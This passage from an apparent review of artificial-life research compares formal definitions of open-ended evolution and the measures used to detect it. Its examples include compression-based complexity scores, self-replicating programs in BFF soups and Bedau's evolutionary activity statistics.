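Adams and colleagues found no successes for the externally driven and random versions at a width of eight. They conclude that only the state-dependent mechanism scales, because the same updating function works with an environment of any size and larger environments give more successes. The state-dependent organisms mostly used rules from Wolfram's two simplest classes, so their long histories did not come from rules that were already complex. But the evidence for scaling is weak. When the organism and environment have equal widths, the percentage of successes shows no clear trend. With the widest environments, it falls as the organism grows, and none of these organisms had more than seven cells.

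"Unbounded" also has a weak meaning here, since an organism of seven cells counts as unbounded if it goes more than 128 steps without repeating. With an environment of seven cells, the organism, its rule and the environment have 2⁷ × 2⁸ × 2⁷ = 4,194,304 joint states, so a state-dependent organism of this size must repeat itself within about four million steps.

The innovation condition is meant to exclude trivial cases, such as a strip cut from a wider automaton running rule 30. The strip may keep changing for more than 2ʷ steps, but Adams and colleagues do not count it as innovative, because a larger isolated automaton with a fixed rule generates it. The same objection applies to their own state-dependent organisms, since organism, rule and environment together form a larger system with one fixed law. Whether a system counts as innovative therefore depends on which isolated systems it is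 compared with.

An isolated counter of w bits repeats after exactly 2ʷ steps, so it fails the test for open-endedness. The leading w digits of a longer counter take more than 2ʷ steps to repeat. They also hold each value for more than one step, which no fixed rule acting on those digits alone could produce. They therefore pass unless the comparison includes the whole longer counter. Cells that an outside source sets at random at every step also pass. Any closed finite computer fails by definition, but one that receives input can pass.

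### Zipf's law as a footprint of unbounded growth

Corominas-Murtra, Seoane and Solé (2016), in *Zipf’s law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution*, apply Kolmogorov complexity to a system's history instead of its current state. If Σ(t) is the list of all states up to time t, they require that:

1. K(Σ(t))/t, the average information per step, never falls.
2. K(Σ(t))/t eventually exceeds any given number.
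3. K(Σ(t+1) | Σ(t)), the information needed to extend the history by one step, is as small as the other constraints allow.

The last condition represents heredity. Without it, a series of ever larger but unrelated objects could qualify. A counter fails because its history up to time t takes only about log t bits to describe, so the average per step falls towards zero. Every other deterministic program fails for the same reason. A source that produces one coin toss per step has a steady average of about one bit, so it fails the second condition.

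Corominas-Murtra and colleagues also use a version for single states, in which K(σₜ) must never fall and must eventually exceed every bound, while K(σₜ₊₁ | σₜ) stays as small as possible. This version again allows random processes to qualify, because a tape that gains one coin toss per step becomes steadily more complex while each step adds only about one bit.

Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Shannon entropy makes it possible to derive a testable prediction. The model is a repertoire, such as the words of a language, that gains one new kind of item at each step. The entropy of a random draw from the repertoire must grow without limit, while each repertoire stays as close as possible to the previous one. The least disruptive way to add a new kind of item is to multiply every existing probability by the same factor θ and give the new kind the remaining 1 − θ. For example, if θ is 0.88,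 three words with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 become four with probabilities 12/25, 6/25, 4/25 and 3/25.

Both sets of numbers follow Zipf's law, in which the probability of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues derive this law as the only solution for large repertoires. If probabilities fell much faster, say as 1/i², the entropy would level off. If they fell more slowly, new items would take a larger share than the growth requires. With 1/√i, for example, a new thousandth item would have nearly four times the probability it has under Zipf's law.

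Zipf's law approximately fits the words of *Moby-Dick*, the folds of known proteins and the modules of artificially evolved circuits. A modified form fits the bricks in Lego models. But the text of *Moby-Dick* is fixed, so a good fit at one moment does not show whether a system is still growing. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues call the law a necessary but not sufficient footprint of open-endedness, since other processes also produce it. Their derivation rules out equally likely outcomes, such as fair coin tosses, only because it assumes that no two items are equally common.

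In the entropy version, the information that the present repertoire carries about any fixed past repertoire tends to zero, even though each step preserves as much as possible. The loss is slow, and under an exact Zipf's law the upper bound on the surviving information only halves when the repertoire grows from a thousand kinds to a million. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues point out that Kolmogorov complexity avoids this paradox, because a string that grows by addition still contains its earlier versions. They conclude that Shannon's theory is of little use for studying how open-ended systems retain their past.

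### Novel but learnable

None of the definitions so far mentions an observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make open-endedness relative to one. A system produces artefacts X₁, X₂, and so on, which could be organisms, designs or scientific papers. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later artefact X_T and incurs a loss ℓ(t,T), which is larger for worse predictions. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions, where E stands for the average over chance:

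- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]. For an observer who stops learning at t, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]. Seeing more of the history always improves the prediction of a given artefact.

The two conditions are meant to exclude noise. An observer watching random static on a television can learn its distribution, after which later static is no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of static, novelty continues, but the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict later ones. An earlier definition by Olivier Sigaud and colleagues required only that new items keep appearing from the observer's point of view. Hughes and colleagues argue that their definition is more precise because it can rule out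 static.

Whether the definition excludes the television depends on how the observer measures loss. Suppose the screen gains one pixel with each picture, and every pixel lights up with the same unknown probability. Each picture slightly improves the observer's estimate of that probability, and larger pictures take more bits to predict, so both conditions hold. If the observer measures loss per pixel instead, novelty disappears. A counter is not open-ended for an observer who has worked out its rule, because that observer can predict every later number. But an observer who always guesses that a future number will equal the latest one seen has an error of T − t, which grows as T increases and shrinks as t increases, so the counter is open-ended for that observer.

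Hughes and colleagues accept that observers will differ on whether a system is open-ended. Successive versions of the Go program AlphaGo are novel and learnable to expert players, but an oracle who knew perfect play would find nothing new in them. The judgment also depends on the observer's memory. Someone reading ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones, and a longer history will then stop helping them predict later ones. The researchers also suggest a weaker form of learnability, which requires only that extra history be unlikely to make predictions worse.

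A closed finite computer has finitely many possible outputs. For an observer whose prediction is fixed at time t, one of these outputs is the most surprising, so novelty must end. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. They cite AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

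### Information that an agent can use

A stream can be novel and learnable without helping anyone do anything better. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make this objection to Hughes and colleagues. Their own definition, published in June 2026, applies to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward that depends on unknown facts θ about the environment. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ as

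B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts θ and the action A, which measures how much the action reflects knowledge of θ. The bit-equivalent is therefore the least information about θ that an agent needs to earn ρ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T steps, grows at least in proportion to T.

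Unbounded reward is not enough for open-endedness. If action number n always gives a reward of n, an agent can get as much reward as it likes by choosing larger numbers, without knowing anything about θ, so the bit-equivalent is zero. This environment is a version of the counter. The bit-equivalent is also zero if the rewards are pure noise with the same average for every action. In an environment with finitely many actions, the bit-equivalent cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of their number, which is three bits for eight actions. It therefore has a fixed maximum for an agent whose actions are outputs of at most N bits, as on a finite computer.

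An infinite set of actions is not enough either. Zhu and Van Roy proved this for a standard case in which the average rewards of the actions are independent draws from one distribution. After T steps the agent has tried at most T actions, and it has no way to tell the untried ones apart. Identifying the best of the T actions takes at most log T units of information, so the bit-equivalent grows at most logarithmically, even if the best reward found rises without limit. Several other classical bandit problems fail because an agent cannot gather information of any kind at a linear rate.

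To show that the definition can be satisfied, Zhu and Van Roy constructed an "insatiable" bandit. It resembles an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. An action turns on a finite number of switches, and the reward is the sum of their values plus noise. About one switch in six has a positive value, so an agent can keep increasing its reward only by learning which ones do.

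Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a random guess consistent with the evidence so far, fails here. Under any such guess, infinitely many untested switches look good, and turning on more and more of them drives the expected reward towards minus infinity. An agent that considers only the first M switches can use at most M bits. Zhu and Van Roy proved that an agent can achieve linear growth by applying Thompson sampling to a range of switches that widens on a suitable schedule. A variant of this environment with rewards of only 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so open-endedness does not require unbounded reward.

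The requirement of linear growth excludes agents that keep learning forever at a slowing rate. The definition also covers only environments whose facts stay fixed and whose state does not depend on earlier actions, so it does not apply directly to an evolving ecosystem, where organisms change the conditions in which their descendants live.

### Can any fixed measure keep up?

The table compares the verdicts on the three test systems.

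| Definition | Counter | Coin tosses | Closed finite computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, weak, with Kolmogorov complexity | passes | a growing record passes | fails |
| Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, strong, with sophistication | fails | fail | fails |
| Adams and colleagues | fails when isolated | pass as outside input | fails |
| Corominas-Murtra and colleagues, whole history | fails | one toss per step fails | fails |
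| Hughes and colleagues | depends on the observer | depends on the loss and on batch size | fails in the long run |
| Zhu and Van Roy | fails | fail | fails |

Because a closed finite computer fails every time, no simulation can satisfy these definitions in full without outside input or a limited time horizon.

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024) that quantifying open-endedness is the wrong goal. Any measure presupposes a model of the system, meaning a list of the kinds of things in it and what they can do. An open-ended system will eventually do something that the model doesn't include, so the measure will miss it. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms that produce open-endedness.

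The argument builds on a classification by Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016). *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* explains its three categories: variation is a new instance of a kind already in the model, innovation changes the model, and emergence, later renamed transformation, changes the concepts in which the model is written. In a model of running animals, a faster runner would be a variation and the first flying animal an innovation. On this account, a system must keep producing innovations and transformations to be open-ended, because variation only explores a space that already exists. Hickinbotham, Clark and colleagues similarly describe open-endedness as moving out of the current state space rather than through it.

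Stepney and Hickinbotham illustrate the problem with eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of symbols act as both molecules and programs. The runs were originally meant to test whether spatial structure protects replicating strings against parasites. It did, and the runs also produced a range of unexpected defences. Stepney and Hickinbotham started with general-purpose measures but had to devise measures specific to Stringmol to analyse particular innovations. They expect any study of an open-ended system to need both kinds of measure.

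Their argument is strongest against measures that count predefined kinds of things. A measure defined on the raw bits of a computer's memory always applies, because whatever evolves there is still a string of bits. But it is hard to use such a measure to distinguish an ecosystem from a program that only counts upward. To do better, a researcher has to specify which features matter, and an open-ended system may make that choice obsolete.

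Hughes and colleagues reply that measurement is possible if the observer keeps learning. Once someone has chosen an observer, experiments can address the objective question of whether a system is open-ended for that observer. They add that all observers whose predictions approach an ideal form of inductive reasoning should eventually agree. This answers part of the objection, since the observer's model can change as the system does. But they also require the loss function to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system, so that the observer cannot invent its own novelty. The observer will therefore miss the next innovation if it appears in a feature that the loss ignores.

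A measure can be useful for comparing systems even if it eventually stops working. Adams and colleagues could rank three mechanisms against the same isolated automata, although none of their organisms could go on changing indefinitely. Experimental work has also continued despite doubts about definitions. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a study of a continuous cellular automaton, cites Stepney and Hickinbotham when calling for more concrete definitions and robust metrics. Stepney and Hickinbotham's argument does change how to read a curve that levels off, because the system may have stalled or may have begun to produce something the measure does not register. A researcher has to inspect the run to find out which.

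## Measuring simulated worlds by how well they compress

The formal definitions of open-endedness mostly rely on quantities that nobody can compute exactly, so experimenters often measure a running simulation by the size of a compressed file instead. They record the state of the world at intervals, blur it or turn it into a string of symbols, compress the result with a program such as gzip, and track the compressed size over time.

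Compressed size is highest for noise, so these studies also need a way to discount it. Some blur the state before compressing it. Others compare the state's compressed size with its entropy, or check how much of its structure persists over time.

### The coffee automaton

A layer of cream on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is the uniform mixture they eventually form. In between, the cream forms tendrils that take much longer to describe. Entropy only rises during this process, so in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) wanted a measure that would rise and then fall as the complexity does.

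Their model is a square grid whose top half starts full of cream particles (ones) and whose bottom half starts full of coffee particles (zeros). At each step, the program swaps two neighbouring particles of different types. The particles interact in that no two can occupy the same cell. In a non-interacting version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and each one moves one cell in a random direction at every step.

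Aaronson and colleagues compressed each state twice with gzip. They used the compressed size of the full grid to estimate entropy. They then replaced each cell with the average over a small square around it, sorted the averages into three classes (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream), and compressed the result. They call this second size the apparent complexity. Averaging removes most of the noise. In a fully mixed cup, a square of 10 by 10 cells contains about 50 cream particles, give or take 5, so almost every average is in the middle class and the averaged grid compresses to a very small size.

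In both versions, the entropy estimate rose, while the apparent complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the width of the cup, and the time to reach it grew in proportion to the number of cells.

The peak in the non-interacting version was an artefact of the blurring. When cream fades smoothly into coffee, the averages in some row lie at the border between two classes, so tiny fluctuations push that row's cells into one class or the other at random. This randomness makes the gzipped file larger. To fix this, Aaronson and colleagues used seven classes instead of three and moved any cell within one class of its row's most common class into that class. This flattened the non-interacting curve, but the interacting curve still rose and fell.

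They had measured how the peak grew with the cup's width before making this correction. The growth was about as close to linear in the non-interacting version as in the interacting one, so it is weak evidence of real structure. A noisy border row also takes more bits to record in a wider cup.

Aaronson and colleagues also proved that the non-interacting version never becomes complex by this measure. They assume that the grid's edges wrap around, so the expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time. The particles move independently, so with high probability every sufficiently large block of cells stays close to its expected amount. A program given the width n and the time t can calculate the corrected picture, so the picture's Kolmogorov complexity is at most log n + log t plus a constant. With ten shades of grey and a cup 100 cells wide, however, the proof requires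 blocks more than 54 cells wide, so it is informative only for much larger cups.

The proof does not extend to interacting particles, and Aaronson and colleagues posed that case as an open problem. Their simulations could not settle it, because a compressor gives only an upper bound on complexity.

The effective complexity of the cup stays low throughout, since a short random process generates every state. Apparent complexity can rise because its model is fixed in advance as the set of all states that blur to the same picture. The choice of blur therefore determines what counts as structure. For example, the correction by rows suits a cup with horizontal layers, but in another world it might erase faint structures that matter.

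### High-order entropy and the BFF soup

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, studied whether self-replicating programs arise from random ones. They introduced high-order entropy to detect the self-replicators. It is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes minus the Kolmogorov complexity per byte, and it is meant to capture the information that only relations between bytes can explain. They approximated the Kolmogorov complexity with the compressed size from brotli, a general-purpose compressor.

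These examples assume a large "soup" of programs, each 64 bytes long:

| Contents of the soup | Entropy per byte (bits) | Compressed bits per byte | High-order entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Zeros only | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Copies of one program, all 64 bytes different | 6 | about 0 | about 6 |
| Copies of one program that uses four byte values equally often | 2 | about 0 | about 2 |

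The score can never exceed 8 bits, the highest possible entropy of a byte, so it can detect a change from noise to copies but not growth without limit. It also depends on the compressor failing to detect some patterns. The simulation's "random" bytes are pseudorandom, so the exact high-order entropy of the random soup would be close to 8. The score is 0 only because brotli cannot find the generator and its seed.

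Most of the experiments used BFF, an extension of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. The soup contains 2¹⁷ = 131,072 programs, which start as random bytes. In each epoch, the simulation pairs programs at random, joins each pair into a 128-byte tape, runs it for a limited number of steps and cuts it in half again. No fitness function rewards any behaviour. Ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, which move two heads along the tape, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one head to the other, or control loops. Programs and data share the tape, so a program can overwrite itself and its partner.

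Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran this soup 1,000 times. In 40% of the runs, high-order entropy jumped within 16,000 epochs as self-replicators filled the soup. To check the measure, they gave each byte in one run an identity tag that was copied along with it. The soup started with about 8.4 million different tags. Without a transition, the number of tags slowly falls to about three million. In this run, it collapsed to a few dominant tags just as high-order entropy jumped, and they traced those tags to a replicator that had arisen around epoch 2,355.

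In a negative case, random soups written in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, stayed almost uniformly random over billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long.

They also tested whether the BFF replicators had been present at the start or had come from random mutation. Only 3 of 1,000 runs made the transition within 128 epochs. When they added one hand-written replicator to the initial soup, 22% did. With no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, about half of the runs made the transition within 16,000 epochs. They concluded that replicators arise mostly through interaction and self-modification.

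### The first replicator and the takeover

All of these comparisons counted jumps in high-order entropy, and a single replicator cannot cause a jump. A hundred copies of a 64-byte program take up less than 0.1% of the soup, and compressing the duplicates saves about 0.006 bits per byte. In an otherwise random soup, the score reaches 1 bit, the threshold that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used when comparing mutation rates, only when about 13% of the programs, or 17,000, are copies. The comparisons therefore missed any replicator that appeared and soon died out.

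In *BFF* (July 2026), a paper from the same Google team, Knierim, Versari and colleagues used a direct test for replicators to distinguish the appearance of the first one from the takeover. The test places a program next to random bytes and runs the pair, then does the same with the offspring and new random bytes, continuing for five generations. It repeats this in several independent chains and counts the bytes that still match the original in at least three of them. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes meet this criterion. Knierim and colleagues call the threshold of 48 somewhat arbitrary, but the results change little for any threshold above about 20.

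They then compared the soup with programs drawn at random:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the BFF soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies that BFF soups write shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

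The best random sampling needed about 1/53 as many programs as interaction did. The value 64 makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one program length apart, so that copies land in the right place.

The advantage depends on tuning by people who know the language. Untuned sampling was about six times slower than interaction. Tuning mattered even more for gradual mutation. When Knierim and colleagues changed only one byte in 200 per round, they needed 1.9 million programs to find a replicator using the best byte frequencies and 950 million using equal frequencies. They conclude that interaction between BFF programs is not an unusually powerful way to search and no longer consider it an effective model of genetic recombination.

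The takeover still requires interaction, because programs that change independently never spread. The 2024 experiments showed that takeovers do not come simply from lucky initial soups or mutations, but not that the first replicator needs interaction. The counts from the two papers are not directly comparable, because the main BFF dialect in the newer work moves the read head automatically after each copy, though Knierim and colleagues report very similar results in several dialects.

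They also re-examined an earlier claim that replicators arise by assembling smaller copied pieces. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces beyond a set level of nesting or combined pieces from too many sources. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat later when the limit was tight. They did not take over the soup, so compression alone would not have revealed them.

Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, reproduced the jump in their own BFF runs. They treat it as a necessary but not sufficient sign of a population with heritable structure, because a regular pattern that does not replicate can also raise the score. For example, a soup filled with copies of one string that contains no instructions could score 6 bits.

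Researchers still read higher scores as greater complexity. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) use high-order entropy to compare soups of 32-byte programs in machine code for the Z80, an early microprocessor. They take larger values to suggest more complex replicators. But once one program has completely taken over a soup, the score is just the entropy of that program's bytes, whether or not those bytes do anything. A hand-written replicator in their system needs only 11 bytes, so the other 21 could raise the score simply by differing from one another.

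Tracking the replicators themselves can show a sequence of new mechanisms that a single compression score would not identify. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) did this in a Z80 soup where programs that evaluated a polynomial correctly got more chances to interact. The first common replicators filled the tape with pairs of load and push instructions, leaving no room for solving tasks. Later, replicators that used a block-copy instruction and needed only a few bytes displaced them. The number of solved tasks fell as the first type spread, then recovered and grew as the second spread. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, programs that copied one byte at a time in a loop took over, though much more slowly.

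### Comparing a world with its own past

High-order entropy describes one moment at a time. *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems* (Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov, 2019) also compares different moments in the same run.

They first measured compressed size alone, running all 256 elementary cellular automata for 512 steps from a single live cell and compressing the final rows. The disordered rules of Wolfram's class 3 produced the longest compressed files, classes 1 and 2 the shortest, and class 4 fell in between. A perfect compressor would not separate the rules this way, because a short program can generate each final row. Slowly spreading disorder can also produce the intermediate lengths typical of class 4.

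To find structures that last, Cisneros and colleagues compressed two states together. If C(A) and C(B) are the compressed sizes of an earlier and a later state, their score is

(C(A) + C(B)) / C(A followed by B).

For example, suppose each state compresses to 100 bytes. If the two states have nothing in common, the pair compresses to about 200 bytes and the score is 1. If the pair compresses to 120 bytes, the score is about 1.67. Rules that leave the row unchanged or only shift it scored highest, so Cisneros and colleagues also required the compressed size to grow during the run. This requirement selected rules with complex but structured behaviour.

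For two-dimensional worlds, a small neural network replaced the compressor. The network learns to predict each cell from its neighbours at time T and is then tested on the state τ steps later. The score is the prediction loss at time T divided by the loss at time T + τ. A rise in loss from 0.4 to 0.5 gives a score of 0.8, which means the local patterns have mostly persisted. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 gives a score of 0.2, because the regularities the network learned soon disappeared. A patterned grid that has stopped changing would score 1, so a high score does not by itself show that anything new is appearing.

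Cisneros and colleagues tested the measures on 500 randomly generated rules with three cell states. They had labelled 46 of the rules as interesting, meaning that they could see non-trivial structures in them. Each measure then had to classify the rules in a held-out 30% of the set:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calling every rule uninteresting | 0.90 |
| Compressed size | 0.913 |
| Lookup table of neighbourhoods | 0.926 |
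| Neural network | 0.953 |

These differences are small. With 150 rules in the test set, compressed size would have classified about two more correctly than the trivial method, and the neural network about eight more. The network's ranking of all 500 rules is better evidence. Its ten highest-scoring rules were all interesting, and its top 100 included 41 of the 46 interesting rules. The lookup table, which records how often each neighbourhood surrounds each cell state, ranked the rules about as well as chance.

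The network also helped find new rules. Among the highest-scoring rules, Cisneros and colleagues picked out several that spontaneously produce gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton known for its gliders, ranked in the top 1% when runs that ended in a static state were excluded. The labels and the final selection still relied on human judgment of what looks interesting.

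### Tierra without its junk

Compressed size includes even the instructions in an organism that have no effect. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish used a related measure that discounts these instructions in Tierra. It depends on how many different programs behave in the same way. The more such programs there are, the less information the behaviour requires.

Tierra's instruction set has 32 instructions, so each one in a program carries 5 bits. Suppose a program is 80 instructions long, and 60 of them must stay fixed while the other 20 can be anything. Then 32²⁰ programs of that length behave identically, and the program's complexity is 80 − 20 = 60 instructions, or 300 bits. By this measure random strings have zero complexity, because they all count as equivalent.

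Standish decided which programs behaved alike by having programs from a long Tierra run compete in pairs in a faster simulator. This gave 26 distinct types. He then estimated how many equivalent programs each type had by exploring its mutations, which took almost eight years of processor time spread over many machines. Counting the positions where any mutation changes behaviour took about three hours and gave similar results, though the fuller estimate was up to 58% higher.

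The run was "size-neutral", meaning that each organism received processor time in proportion to its length, so long programs were not at a disadvantage. Over six billion executed instructions, the maximum program length rose from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity did not grow. The highest complexity, about 70 instructions, belonged to an 80-instruction program present at the start. A 397-instruction program that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions had a complexity of only about 34. Compressing each organism's code could have suggested that complexity grew, because longer programs with varied junk produce larger compressed files.

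Standish points out that the run was not especially long and that the values depend on how one defines behaviour. He also cites Avida, a similar system, in which complexity did increase when the experimenters rewarded a series of computing tasks, although they had made the environment more complex themselves.

### What a compressor misses

Common compressors look for repeated strings and frequent symbols. In *Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles*, Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér (2018) therefore consider them closer to Shannon entropy than to Kolmogorov complexity. Gzip, for example, rarely shortens the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) notes that such output must pass every fast test for randomness, including compression with gzip.

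According to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022), standard compressors should give reasonable estimates of complexity for systems with no more computing power than a finite-state machine, but poor estimates for systems that have high computing power or produce many pseudorandom patterns. This is a problem for research on open-endedness, because worlds of evolving programs have high computing power.

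Compressors can also miss repetitions that are far apart. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) stresses that popular ones detect repetitions only within a sliding window, which for gzip is 32,768 bytes. A grid of 256 by 256 cells, stored at one byte per cell, takes up 65,536 bytes. If an experimenter joins two successive states of this grid into one file, a structure that has not moved lies 65,536 bytes after its earlier copy, too far for gzip to match them. Writing a grid as a single line of bytes also separates vertically neighbouring cells. This is why Cisneros and colleagues turned to prediction for two-dimensional worlds.

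Compressors also work poorly on very small patterns, which contain too little data for them to find repetitions. Zenil and colleagues cut a grid into blocks of 4 by 4 cells and looked up how often small, randomly chosen Turing machines produce each block. The more often they produce it, the lower its estimated complexity. The grid's total complexity is the sum of the estimates for each distinct block, plus log₂ n bits for each block that occurs n times. In the Game of Life, this method detected the changing shapes of a single glider, and it tracked small changes in other patterns better than a standard compressor did. Across a large grid, however, it detects only exact repetitions of blocks.

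Shalizi objects to using file compressors to estimate Kolmogorov complexity, and says that many scientists are "strangely in denial" about its being uncomputable. Aaronson and colleagues reply that gzip gave consistent results at reasonable speed in their experiments, and that other compressors produced curves of similar shape. *Lempel-Zip Complexity Reference* (2017) recommends running several compressors and keeping the smallest result, which is the tightest upper bound. A weak compressor overstates apparent complexity, which is a compressed size, but understates high-order entropy, which is calculated by subtracting a compressed size.

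The choice of blur can matter more than the choice of compressor. Cisneros (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, took the 100 highest-scoring of 3,600 cellular automata, ran them on grids of 4,096 by 4,096 cells and shrank the results eightfold in each direction. After local averaging, the kind of blur used for the coffee automaton, 19.3% still counted as interesting by the neural-network score. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, raised this to 84.2%, and a simpler method that explicitly keeps rare patterns reached 82.4%. Averaging did badly because it favours the most common state in each block. In one automaton it erased long lines four cells wide, which the other methods preserved.

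## Counting what survives selection

Evolutionary activity statistics measure survival by recording how long each innovation stays in use. If useful innovations last, an observer can use these records to find them. The size of a compressed file reflects how much structure a world contains, but not whether natural selection keeps it there.

*Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) introduced the approach with a simulated world of "strategic bugs" that search a grid for food. Each bug carries a table of 1,024 genes, one for every combination of food levels it can sense, and each gene prescribes a move. Moves use energy, so a gene that bugs keep using for many generations must bring in more energy from food than its move uses. Bedau and Packard counted persistent use because most new genes are useless, and a gene can persist without being used.

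### Counters

Later versions usually count presence instead of use. The experimenter first chooses a component, the unit to track, such as a gene, a genotype or a family of species. Each component gets a counter that rises by one at every time step in which the component exists. When the component dies out, its counter drops out of the totals. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, calculate four statistics from the counters:

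- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Total activity is the sum of their counters.
- Mean cumulative activity is total activity divided by diversity.
- New activity is the sum of the counters that lie in a narrow window, divided by diversity. The window covers the lowest ages that count as evidence of adaptive value.

In this example, component A exists throughout, B dies out after step 2, and C appears at step 2. The only age in the window is 3.

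| Step | A | B | C | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

B never reaches the age of 3, so it adds nothing to new activity. Its extinction also removes two units from the total, so the total doesn't change at step 3. At step 5 the mean is still rising, although nothing new has reached the age of 3. The test needs both statistics because a system can keep its old adaptations forever without producing any more.

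### What the shadow run subtracts

A component may have lasted because it was useful or because it was lucky. To tell which, experimenters run a shadow, a copy of the system in which chance replaces selection. In the version that Bedau and colleagues use, the shadow has the same mutation rate as the real run, and whenever a creature is born or dies in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces or dies. Shadow creatures have no bodies or behaviour, only genotypes, so the genotypes that still last a long time do so by chance.

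The experimenter then subtracts the shadow's activity from the real run's. If the shadow's mean activity at step 5 were 3, only 1.5 of the 4.5 in the table would count as evidence of adaptation.

Genotypes can survive a long time by chance. Rechtsteiner and Bedau (1999), in *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity*, measured the average age of genotypes in two simple worlds of food-seeking bugs and in their shadows. In the shadows, the average age was inversely proportional to the mutation rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth made genotypes about ten times as old without any selection. Genotypes in the real runs lasted longer than those in the shadows, as one would expect if selection preserves good ones.

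Every new system needs its own shadow, and results from different shadows are hard to compare. Rechtsteiner and Bedau therefore built a general shadow with five settings: the population size, the reproduction rate, the mutation rate, the number of gene positions and the number of variants at each position. It closely matched the shadows built specifically for the two bug worlds. They expected it to match less closely for systems such as Tierra, where genomes change length.

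The shadow also determines where to put the window for new activity. Low ages make up a larger share of the counts in the shadow than in the real run, and high ages a smaller share. Bedau and colleagues centre the window on the age where the two shares are equal. In one of their runs this age was 210,000 steps, and the window extended from 170,000 to 250,000.

### Three classes of dynamics and the fossil record

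Bedau and colleagues sorted long-term behaviour into three classes, after subtracting the shadow where there was one.

| Class | Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | bounded | zero | zero | all shadows; Echo at extreme settings |
| 2 | bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at intermediate settings |
| 3 | unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

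Later authors sometimes number the classes differently, and in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* the unbounded class is class 4. A statistic counts as unbounded here only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, approaches a limit above zero. One that grows forever, but only as the square root of time, counts as bounded.

Echo is John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. Each agent displays some strings of letters as tags and hides others as conditions. Two agents interact when a tag of one matches a condition of the other. Bedau and colleagues varied Echo's mutation rate, the probability of interaction and the "metabolic tax", the resources that agents give up to stay alive.

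With almost no mutation in Echo, a single genotype took over and its age rose by one at every time step. The same happened in its shadow, so subtracting the shadow's activity left nothing. With mutation at nearly every birth, almost every agent had its own genotype and selection had no detectable effect. At intermediate mutation rates, if agents interacted often and the tax was substantial, new and mean activity were clearly higher in Echo than in its shadow. But diversity always levelled off, so Echo never got beyond class 2.

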